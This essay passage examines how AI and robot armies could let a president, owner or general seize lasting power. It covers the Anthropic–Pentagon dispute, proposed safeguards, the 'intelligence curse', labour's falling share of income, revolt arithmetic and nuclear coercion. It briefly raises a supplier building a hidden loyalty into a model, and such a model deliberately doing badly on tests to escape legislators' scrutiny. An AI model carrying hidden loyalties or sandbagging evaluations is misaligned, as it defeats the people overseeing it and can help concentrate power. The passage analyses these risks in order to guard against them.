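On 22 October 2025 Elon Musk asked Tesla's investors whether he would have at least a strong influence over "this robot army" if the company built it. In *Elon Musk Makes Suspicious Remarks About His Robot Army*, Tangermann wondered whether Musk was thinking of using Tesla's Optimus humanoids as soldiers.

Musk wanted more voting power at Tesla. He was asking shareholders to approve a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, and he hoped to raise his stake from about 13 per cent to 25 per cent. To earn the full amount, he would have to meet targets that included delivering a million Optimus robots. He told investors that he wanted influence and "not control", and that they should still be able to fire him if he went insane. Shareholders approved the package two weeks later.

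Nothing in these remarks suggests a plan to arm the robots, which Tesla had shown folding T-shirts and handing out popcorn. But Musk clearly thought influence over a very large number of robots mattered for reasons other than money. He also worried that other shareholders could throw him out after he had built them, so even the richest man in the world did not expect his wealth alone to give him command of his company's robots.

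Tesla would sell many of the robots, but if it kept the power to update their software, it could still change what they did. In a political crisis, that power might matter more than legal ownership of the robots or the company.

### Why a president is likelier to win

A class cannot give orders, so if the rich had a robot army, they would have to choose someone to command it. The rest would then depend on that person's goodwill. This would put their wealth at risk, since most large fortunes consist of shares, bonds and land, which are valuable because courts and officials enforce the owner's rights. If one owner overthrew the government, the others would keep their property only if he allowed it.

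The rich can have a great deal of power without commanding anything. They can pay for election campaigns, own newspapers and threaten to move their money abroad, and they often don't have to conspire because they want the same things. In this version of the argument, the government would command the robots and the owners would influence the government.

Their influence could grow if AI companies came to provide most of the government's income, a situation Forethought's researchers compare to the resource curse. A president who depended on that income would have to listen to the companies, but he would also command the police who could seize them, so it is hard to say which side would have more power. Being a major taxpayer did not protect Khodorkovsky's oil company from seizure.

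A head of state already has most of what an owner would have to acquire. He commands an army, pays for it with taxes, and can legally buy as many weapons as the legislature will fund. He can openly ask for obedient robots and say national defence requires them, while an owner has to hide his plan from the start. Some states also have nuclear weapons, which no private owner has.

Generals have a better record of seizing power than owners or presidents. Soldiers led most of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But a general's power depends on the officers and troops who follow him. If robots obeyed the head of state directly, a president could remove a disloyal general just by cancelling his access to them. If they obeyed whoever held the local command, a general would be more dangerous than he is now, because nobody below him could refuse his orders.

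### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States in 2026 tested how far an AI company could limit a government's use of its technology. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for military work banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

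Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

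At 3.47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She struck down the label under one law and blocked the wider bans, but agreed that the department could choose another supplier.

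On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The same court had refused in April to suspend the label, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. But at a hearing in May one of its judges, Karen Henderson, called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

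On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

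The state looked stronger than the owner after this dispute. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, while the Pentagon had a deal with a competitor the same day. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its written limits and could not see directly how the department used Claude. But the company still had some power. It won in one court, and Judge Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

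Anthropic was also trying to prevent the automation of force, whereas Smith's Robot Lords automate it. Hegseth's side can fairly reply that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and that a company with a veto over the army has the kind of private power Smith feared. Such a veto can restrain a bad president, but the company can also misuse it.

The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them the way it would check hardware. A supplier could therefore build a hidden loyalty into a model. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than other companies'. But if the Pentagon can't inspect Claude, it presumably can't inspect the models that replaced it either.

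### Safeguards

Forethought's researchers propose dividing command of military AI so that no one person controls enough of it for a coup. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people, perhaps including a judge who could block an operation. This would restore some of the protection against coups that now comes from having many human officers. But a president usually appoints those officers and can replace them with friends. In a war against an enemy whose machines act within seconds, commanders would have a strong argument for skipping the approvals.

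If an army bought robots from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's robots would affect only part of the army. This safeguard against owners would fail if the suppliers all used the same company's AI to design their products, because the loyalty or a security flaw could then end up in all of them. Having several suppliers also makes each one easier to replace, and so easier for the government to overrule. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because he had other companies to turn to.

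AI could also refuse unlawful orders. This comes closest to replacing soldiers who refuse, like Major General Xu in Beijing, and the researchers tentatively suggest an absolute rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. But someone has to decide what is lawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may each accuse the other of breaking the law, and a president with a good AI lawyer could produce a plausible justification for almost any order. A machine that decides for itself what is lawful might decide badly, and generals may not want to buy it. The Washington court has already treated the danger of a model stopping mid-operation as a good reason to reject a supplier.

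Legislators could supervise both the companies and the army. The researchers want members of all the main parties to know what the strongest models can do and who is using them. But legislators depend on what others show them, and a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests. The president's party may also control the legislature and choose not to investigate.

Forethought's researchers admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still think the safeguards would help, because many people would seize power only if it were easy. They also argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Anthropic dispute casts doubt on how much protection this gives, since the government can still punish the supplier and buy from another with looser terms. Limits built into a model would be harder to get around than limits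 in a contract, but Hegseth could also have refused to buy a model with such limits.

The last proposal is a treaty on autonomous weapons. Halfway through November's conference in Geneva, a majority of the countries in the UN's weapons convention wanted binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention's 128 members make decisions by consensus, so one country can block a decision. After Russia objected, the talks ended on 21 November with only a vague promise of further work, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

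Countries that favour a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines in the 1990s. The United States and Russia, which are among the countries most likely to build large robot armies, would probably stay out. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban because a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous.

Even a treaty that everyone signed might do little to prevent rule by robots, because the convention deals with war. It can apply to civil wars but not to riots or ordinary policing, so a president could send autonomous robots against a crowd at home without violating it.

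## What happens when the rich no longer need workers

A ruler with an obedient robot army could still depend on the population for work and taxes. In autumn 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike, and production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to under 2 million. The Shah had one of the largest armies in the region, but his soldiers could not run the oilfields properly, and he left the country in January 1979.

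Refusing to pay taxes can work too. In 1990 millions of people in Britain did not pay the poll tax, a new local tax, and the courts could not keep up with the cases. The next year the government announced that it would abolish the tax.

Strikes and tax revolts work only if employers need the labor or the government needs the money. Full automation, in which machines do every job more cheaply than people can, would end both needs. A factory without workers would keep running through a general strike. People without wages would owe no income tax, so the government would get its revenue by taxing the machines' owners or by running machines of its own.

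The owners might not need everyone else as customers either. The LessWrong essay *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests that if 10,000 people owned all the robots and the AI that ran them, they could trade with one another in goods their machines had made and leave everyone else out. A reader who discussed Smith's essay on Kling's blog asked why the Robot Lords would run huge farms if not to sell food to the masses. But people with no wages would have little to spend unless the owners gave them money first, and the owners could use the farmland for something else.

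### AI as a new kind of oil

In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, Smith wrote that many people already worried that the richest 1 per cent would stop needing the other 99 per cent, but he was scared that the rich might also stop fearing them. He drew a comparison with Saudi Arabia and other oil states, whose governments need little from most citizens but spend heavily to prevent a revolt, and asked what those countries would look like once repression became cheaper.

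Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. A government that expects to tax engineers for forty years has a reason to build schools. If AI does the engineering, that reason disappears, even if parents still want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about three-quarters of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share close to that of Saudi oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived.

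Smith, Drago and Laine all imagine powerful people who stop caring about everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much the same could happen without anyone wanting it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and most consumers get their money by working. The economy therefore produces what people want mainly because it needs their work. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies where AI made decisions faster, so even a kind employer would have to hand decisions to AI or close.

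In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even as the economy booms. The researchers also worry about the usual remedy, a government income for everybody. Citizens have leverage over their government when they pay for it, but if it supports them out of taxes on AI, that leverage shifts to the government.

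The comparison with oil understates the danger in one way, because oil states still need oil workers, whose strikes helped bring down the Shah of Iran. It overstates the danger in another, because an AI company can lose its income within months if a rival sells a better model for less, while an oilfield keeps most of its value whatever the neighbours do. The profits from AI might then go to whoever owns the chips, power stations and land. That would change which few people became rich, but would do little for people who owned none of these things, apart from making goods cheaper.

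### What oil has done to democracy

Between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with a lot of oil were about as likely to become democracies as those without much. After 1979, those without much oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with a lot. Countries also seem to become more democratic as their oil runs down. In the 15 years after countries' oil production peaked, their scores on a democracy index rose by about nine percentage points relative to the trend, according to the Center for Global Development's *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*.

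In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil makes countries less democratic. They suspected earlier researchers of confusing cause and effect, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed. Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and started to collect money that had mostly gone to foreign companies. The study of countries past their peak fits this reply, because most of the effect it found came from countries that peaked after 1980.

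If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters a lot. In the United States today, private companies own the leading AI models, which looks more like the oil industry before 1970 than after. A president would gain the independence of an oil ruler only if his government taxed those companies heavily or took them over. Those are also the two most obvious ways to share their wealth with the public.

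Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more reliably than it destroys existing democracies. When Norway struck oil in 1969, it had been an independent democracy for more than sixty years and had competent officials and a free press. It put its oil money into a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

Drago and Laine take Norway as proof that good government can break the curse, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of what happens without it. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that institutions were the cause. Norway is also a weak test of full automation because, like every democracy so far, it still needs its people's labour. Oil brings in only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, and most of the rest depends on Norwegians working.

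### Wealth after wages

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, that this was not true of the past but probably will be true in the future because of AI. Until now, they say, capital has needed labour. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more hammers, the return on each one fell and wages rose. This kept inequality from growing without limit. Robots that can swing the hammers themselves would end this restraint, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

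Most people own little that would gain from full automation. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of the country owns, and ordinary houses are not much use in automated production. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise the coefficient to something like 0.95, even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

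In practice the rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies that small investors cannot. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 8 per cent, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after fifty years and more than six times as large after a century. In the past heirs often squandered the money, or a newcomer with a good idea overtook them. But if AI ran the investments and started the new companies, there would be fewer newcomers, and a poor person would have no wages to save.

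To stop this, Trammell and Patel propose a steep global tax on capital. A country would struggle to do it alone, because investors could build their next robot factory somewhere else. At a 5 per cent return, an investor with equal holdings in two countries who put all new money into the one with lower taxes would have twice as much there after a little over eight years. At 100 per cent, it would take less than a year.

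In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that the essay goes straight to an extreme case. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, machines would have to replace people perfectly in every job, or capital would have to keep piling up forever without its return falling too far. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year on top of what they lose as their machines wear out. Rapid progress makes that harder to earn, since next year's chips make this year's less valuable. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and then stop, and says Séb Krier, another writer on AI, reached much the same conclusion. In *Dos Capital*, another reply to the essay, Zvi complains that people making economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated.

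The political argument does not need labour's share to reach zero, but workers would keep some power in Albrecht's middle case. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If it is 2, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of equipment leads firms to use about 20 per cent more equipment per worker. In the formula economists usually use, the output left during a general strike is then the square of capital's share of income:

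| Labour's share of income | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 2% | 4% |

Workers who earned a fifth of all income could still cut the owners' output by over a third by striking. Most estimates put today's elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1, and at that level production stops completely without labour. So strikes could lose most of their force well before machines replaced all workers, though real strikes would do more damage at first because firms need time to bring in machines.

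Albrecht also warns that capital taxes would hurt workers while production still depends on them, because the taxes would reduce investment, leaving workers with fewer machines to use and lower wages. But if governments wait to impose a heavy tax until labour hardly matters, the owners might be strong enough to refuse it.

### Labour's share in 2026

American workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, but their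 measure covers the whole economy.

AI probably explains little of the fall in workers' share of America's income so far, since most of it came before anyone used a chatbot at work. GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, with automation and perhaps AI contributing more recently. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even recent productivity gains predate AI.

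Since early 2000 the labour share has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take another 125 years to reach zero. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a faster fall over the past year, of 1.6 per cent, or nearly 0.9 points. At that rate the share would reach zero in about 60 years. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because full automation would not arrive at a steady pace.

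A lower share also doesn't mean that employers need workers less. In the third quarter, people worked as many hours as before while output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers, a tiny part of the American workforce, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of roughly 62 per cent over six years. For premise 5, a similar strike that failed because the ports ran without the dockworkers would be more worrying than a lower share.

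### A small chance of revolt in a very rich economy

If people can no longer strike, they may still be able to revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same income from oil and other resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 a person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, think Oman's rulers were generous because they feared an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them in the 1960s and 1970s. They spent oil money on clinics and schools to reduce its support.

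Eibl and Hertog then compared oil states. The share of children in secondary school was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years in states that faced such a threat than in those that did not. Movements that only wanted to secede had no such effect. Rulers could have relied on force alone, but their soldiers might have defected, a risk that a robot army would reduce.

The revolt condition from earlier shows how far this could go. Revolt pays if

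p(1−μ) > 1−θ

where θ is the share of income held by the rich, μ is the share that a revolt would destroy, and p is the chance that it succeeds. Automation pushes θ towards 1, which gives the poor more reason to revolt. Automated force lowers p, which gives them less chance of winning.

Suppose the rich hold 98 per cent of income, and a revolt would destroy 30 per cent of all income and have a 5 per cent chance of success. The poor could then expect 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5 per cent of current income from revolting, compared with the 2 per cent they have now, so they would still gain on average. To prevent a revolt, the rulers would have to raise the poor's share from 2 to 3.5 per cent. That would cost them 1.5 per cent of income, which is better for them than a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything.

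A share of 3.5 per cent sounds miserable, but the economy might be much larger by then. If it were 30 times today's size, which would take about 36 years at a growth rate of 10 per cent, then

30 × 0.035 = 1.05

so the poor would receive slightly more than all of today's income. In the first example, with the rich holding 60 per cent, the poor had 0.4 of it. They would be more than two and a half times as rich as before, although almost everything belonged to someone else.

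This good result depends entirely on p. The table shows the same larger economy, assuming that the rulers take everything the threat of revolt does not protect.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Poor's share of income | Poor's income, where all of today's income is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.05 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At about 2 per cent, the poor are no better off than they are now. If p is zero, the left side of the condition is zero, so revolt is never worthwhile, however little the poor have. The rulers need to concede nothing and could take the last 2 per cent as well. Growth does not help the poor in that case, because a zero share of an economy 30 times larger is still zero. Smith's prediction of a starving crowd outside the walls therefore comes true only if robots are almost perfect at suppressing revolt. If the robots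 won 95 times out of 100, ordinary people in this example would be richer than they are today.

This arithmetic could be wrong for several reasons. An economy 30 times larger would not have 30 times as much land, so food and housing might cost far more. Most people would not risk their lives on a one-in-twenty chance. A ruler can also misjudge p and concede too little. He may avoid funding schools and clinics for fear that healthy, educated people would organise better, which would raise p. Small concessions can also provoke conflict. Cordella and Onder (2020) found in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can start one.

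The condition also counts only revolts that take over the economy. Trammell and Patel point out that people whose work nobody needs can still have power if they are able to destroy things. They imagine a disgruntled worker who demands $100,000 a year not to release a virus. A ruler would find it very hard to ignore millions of people with that ability, but might respond with far harsher surveillance instead of paying them. A society that relied on such threats would also be dangerous to live in.

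### Would they share anyway?

Owners might share even if they feared no one, because it would cost them little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could create enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. On the figures above, the rulers could double the poor's current income by giving up less than 3 per cent of their own.

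The rich might not support everyone else even if doing so cost them little. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, and most have never met it. Voters in those countries mostly don't wish the poor any harm, but they would rather spend the money on other things, and the people who would benefit from the aid can't vote there.

But another reader on Kling's blog thought that a handful of benevolent Robot Lords would be enough to make life fairly pleasant for most people. If owners with 5 per cent of the income in the larger economy gave away half their share, the gifts would equal three-quarters of today's entire income. The other owners might not allow this if they saw a well-fed population as a threat. Trammell and Patel's argument about saving also suggests that generous owners would hold a shrinking part of the economy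 over several generations, because they would reinvest less than owners who gave nothing away.

Broad share ownership would make people less dependent on the kindness of the rich. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and a country could do the same with shares in AI companies. But *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that shares are worthless if a few people control the machines. The essay suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key, so that the machines would obey an order only if enough people agreed to it. Nobody has shown how to do this for a whole country without letting a small group block any order.

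A commenter on the essay replies that the rich also depend on legal titles, and that AI gives them no special advantage over a government that commands the army and can tax them. Citizens of a democracy would still have votes, and the commenter doubts that American democracy depends on labour's share of income. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage anyone from working hard.

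The essay replies that institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, until the people at the top gradually noticed what they could get away with. The history of oil gives some support to both views. Norway kept its democracy after it found oil, but it still needed its workers, and many dictators with oil never had to give people a vote. Votes look like the best of these protections, if the army obeys whoever wins. People who want a public fund or a tax on the machines would do better to get it into law while workers can still close the ports by striking.

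## What nuclear weapons add

In 1979 foreign armies overthrew two of the world's most murderous rulers. Vietnam drove Pol Pot out of Phnom Penh, and Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. A country with a bigger robot army could overthrow a ruler who relied on one, so the argument that a few people could rule permanently depends on their having nuclear weapons too.

A ruler with a robot army might use nuclear weapons to deter invasion, to frighten his own population, or to win disputes with rival rulers. Nuclear weapons have been good at deterring invasion but much worse at extracting concessions from other countries, and they are close to useless for governing people.

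### Keeping foreign armies out

A robot army deters an invader only if it could win or inflict heavy losses. A ruler with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy the invader's cities, so even a poor country can deter a rich one. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow and kill him. North Korea kept its programme, and nobody has invaded it. NATO governments have armed Ukraine since 2022 but have not sent their armies to fight Russia, largely because they fear nuclear war.

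Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's nuclear bombers, and the fleet shrank from about 67 aircraft to about 60 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries then took care to avoid escalation (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

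Nuclear weapons also do little to stop foreigners from helping rebels. The United States armed the Afghans who fought the Soviet army throughout the 1980s, and a foreign government could likewise send drones to the enemies of a ruler with a robot army. Premise 6, that nuclear weapons would keep outsiders away, is therefore fairly safe if it covers only invading armies, but doubtful if it covers all outside help.

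### Killing without an army's consent

The Harvard professor Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons have already freed leaders from one of the oldest limits on their power, the need to persuade soldiers to fight their wars. She finds this limit in the *Iliad*, where the soldiers' consent is crucial, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book. She thinks the American Constitution protects the same limit by giving Congress the power to declare war and spreading weapons among the population through the Second Amendment, but a president who can launch missiles alone bypasses both provisions.

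According to *Scarry thoughts* (Gregory, 2014), Scarry argues that conventional war allows many levels of consent, while the victims of torture or a nuclear attack give none. While Congress was considering his impeachment, Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes (Kennys' *Thermonuclear Monarchy*).

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons push states towards despotism because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to use them. That leaves no time for a legislature to debate, so the decision falls to one person, whom nobody can hold to account before the missiles land. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes Winner's view that the bomb needs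 a centralised and rigid chain of command, which "must be authoritarian; there is no other way".

Democracies have had nuclear weapons for eighty years without becoming despotisms. Liz Truss could have ordered a nuclear strike during her seven weeks as British prime minister, but her own party still forced her out. This does not refute Winner's claim, because he was describing the organisation around the bomb and wanted democracies to stop its practices from spreading. Deudney's claim is harder to test. American presidents have gained power since 1945, but a large standing army and the Cold War would probably have given them some of it even without nuclear weapons.

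Scarry exaggerates how much consent there was in earlier wars. The people of Hamburg and Tokyo did not agree to the firebombing of their cities, and conscripts who refused to fight could go to prison or be shot. Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a review of the book, calls her case "highly abstract". But she is right that killing millions of people with rifles takes a great many willing soldiers, while a nuclear attack takes a few hundred people at most. In that sense, nuclear weapons replaced most of the people needed for mass killing long before anyone built an armed robot.

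### A bad way to govern

Nixon resigned within months of his boast. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads, and South Africa's white government gave up power in 1994 after secretly building six bombs and then dismantling them. The ability to kill millions of people didn't help these governments stay in power, because they wanted to govern those people, or at least to keep the country they lived in.

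The costs can be compared for a rebellious city of 5 million people. At the earlier rate of 2.3 million robots for 340 million people, tripled because the city is hostile, the ruler would need about 100,000 robots to control it:

100,000 × $50,000 = $5 billion

If each inhabitant produced $80,000 a year, the city's annual output would be $400 billion. A ruler who bombed it would lose output worth eighty times the price of the robots in the first year alone, and fallout might reach where he lives. If production were fully automated, he would not need the workers, but he would still lose the factories, ports and power stations.

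The people of the city can work this out too, so they have good reason to doubt his threat. They might believe it if he were about to lose everything, or if the rebels held a remote area with nothing he wanted. Even then, he would have less destructive ways to kill the rebels. Syria's government used barrel bombs and chemical weapons against rebel suburbs in the 2010s and still had land to govern afterwards.

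### What happened when nuclear states made demands

Threats between governments are much better documented than threats by rulers against their own people. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if refused. Some demands came from several states at once, so the cases gave 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

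| | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Challenger had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Challenger had none | 32% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and several other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference in success between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. Larger arsenals did not help either. Argentina stayed in the Falklands in 1982 despite Britain's nuclear weapons, and after overthrowing Pol Pot, Vietnam ignored China's demand that it leave Cambodia. Nuclear and non-nuclear states also took similar risks, making a show of force in 78 and 74 per cent of cases respectively.

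Their explanation also applies to a ruler with a robot army. A challenger often wants to take a city or territory, and a nuclear attack might destroy it. Carrying out the threat would also turn much of the world against him, which isn't worth it unless his survival is at stake. They accept that nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because a government defending itself may well be fighting for its survival.

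Nuclear states might make harder demands, which would hide any advantage their weapons gave them. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked this by counting demands about territory or leadership, a crude measure of difficulty, and found that these made up 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands and 72 per cent of other states'. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, objects that the success rate of threats may be the wrong thing to measure. A stronger state can ask for more, so it could fail as often as a weaker one and still gain much more.

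Kroenig (2013) distrusts the data altogether. Some of the statistical models make militarily weak states look better at coercion than strong ones, which he thinks shows an error in how the cases were chosen or scored. Using an older set of international crises, he found that the state with more nuclear weapons usually won. He argues that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore risk more. But many of those crises involved no threat. One apparent American victory over the Soviet Union was a hostage rescue in the Congo in 1964, when the United States demanded nothing from the Soviets.

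Both sides mostly counted threats by states that had nuclear weapons, rather than threats to use them. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found only ten explicit or tacit nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to force a change. Three plausibly worked: America's against Japan in 1945, a Soviet threat against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which each side got some of what it wanted. That 30 per cent success rate is about the same as for non-nuclear states in the larger study, but one more success would have made it 40 per cent.

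Some scholars think nuclear threats work best when they surprise the target, as in Japan in 1945. A government that knows about an arsenal and enters a crisis anyway has usually decided that the issue is worth the risk. By that reasoning, nuclear threats would work badly against rebels, who would know about the ruler's bombs before they rebelled.

The evidence therefore favours those who doubt that nuclear threats can force countries to give in to demands, with some exceptions. A ruler with a robot army might be most dangerous if he used nuclear weapons to protect an ordinary invasion. His robots could take a neighbour's territory intact, which bombs cannot do, while his missiles discouraged other countries from joining the war. Russia has tried something like this in Ukraine with human soldiers.

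### The people who look after the bombs

A nuclear arsenal needs people to keep old warheads working, guard and move them, crew the submarines and missile bunkers, and run the communications that carry launch orders. America's warhead laboratories and factories alone employ tens of thousands of people. Most of them could not stop a launch once it was ordered, but the arsenal would slowly become unreliable without them.

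The rules on who can order a launch vary by country. An American president can order one alone. According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), Russia has three "nuclear briefcases", held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and most informed sources think any one of them could launch a strike. In Pakistan the army would almost certainly have the final say.

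Every nuclear government wants its weapons to fire whenever the right person gives the order and never otherwise. These aims conflict, because each extra lock or approval might stop a proper order from getting through. Governments have tended to favour the first aim. Until 1998 Britain had bombs that crews armed by turning a bicycle-lock key, and in 2013 the captains of its missile submarines could still launch without any signal from outside.

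Automation could easily replace the officers who turn the launch keys, since they do very little during a launch except decide whether to obey. It would also remove people who might refuse, as the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov did when he would not agree to fire a nuclear torpedo near Cuba in October 1962. Long submarine patrols would be another reason to automate. British patrols have grown from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200, and Kristensen and Korda say this may have contributed to accidents and problems among the crews. Skilled repair of warheads and submarines would be harder to automate, as is the work of a robot army's mechanics.

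So far, governments seem to use AI mainly for support tasks, such as predicting equipment failures, running training simulators and monitoring forces. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate if its leaders were dead, but even that system left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

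A ruler might want to keep these officers anyway, because machines that obeyed every correctly coded order would also obey anyone who had stolen the codes. Two attempted coups illustrate this danger.

### Algiers, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. France was about to test a nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, the rebels wanted General Jean Thiry, who commanded the testing grounds, to give them control of the device, and he refused.

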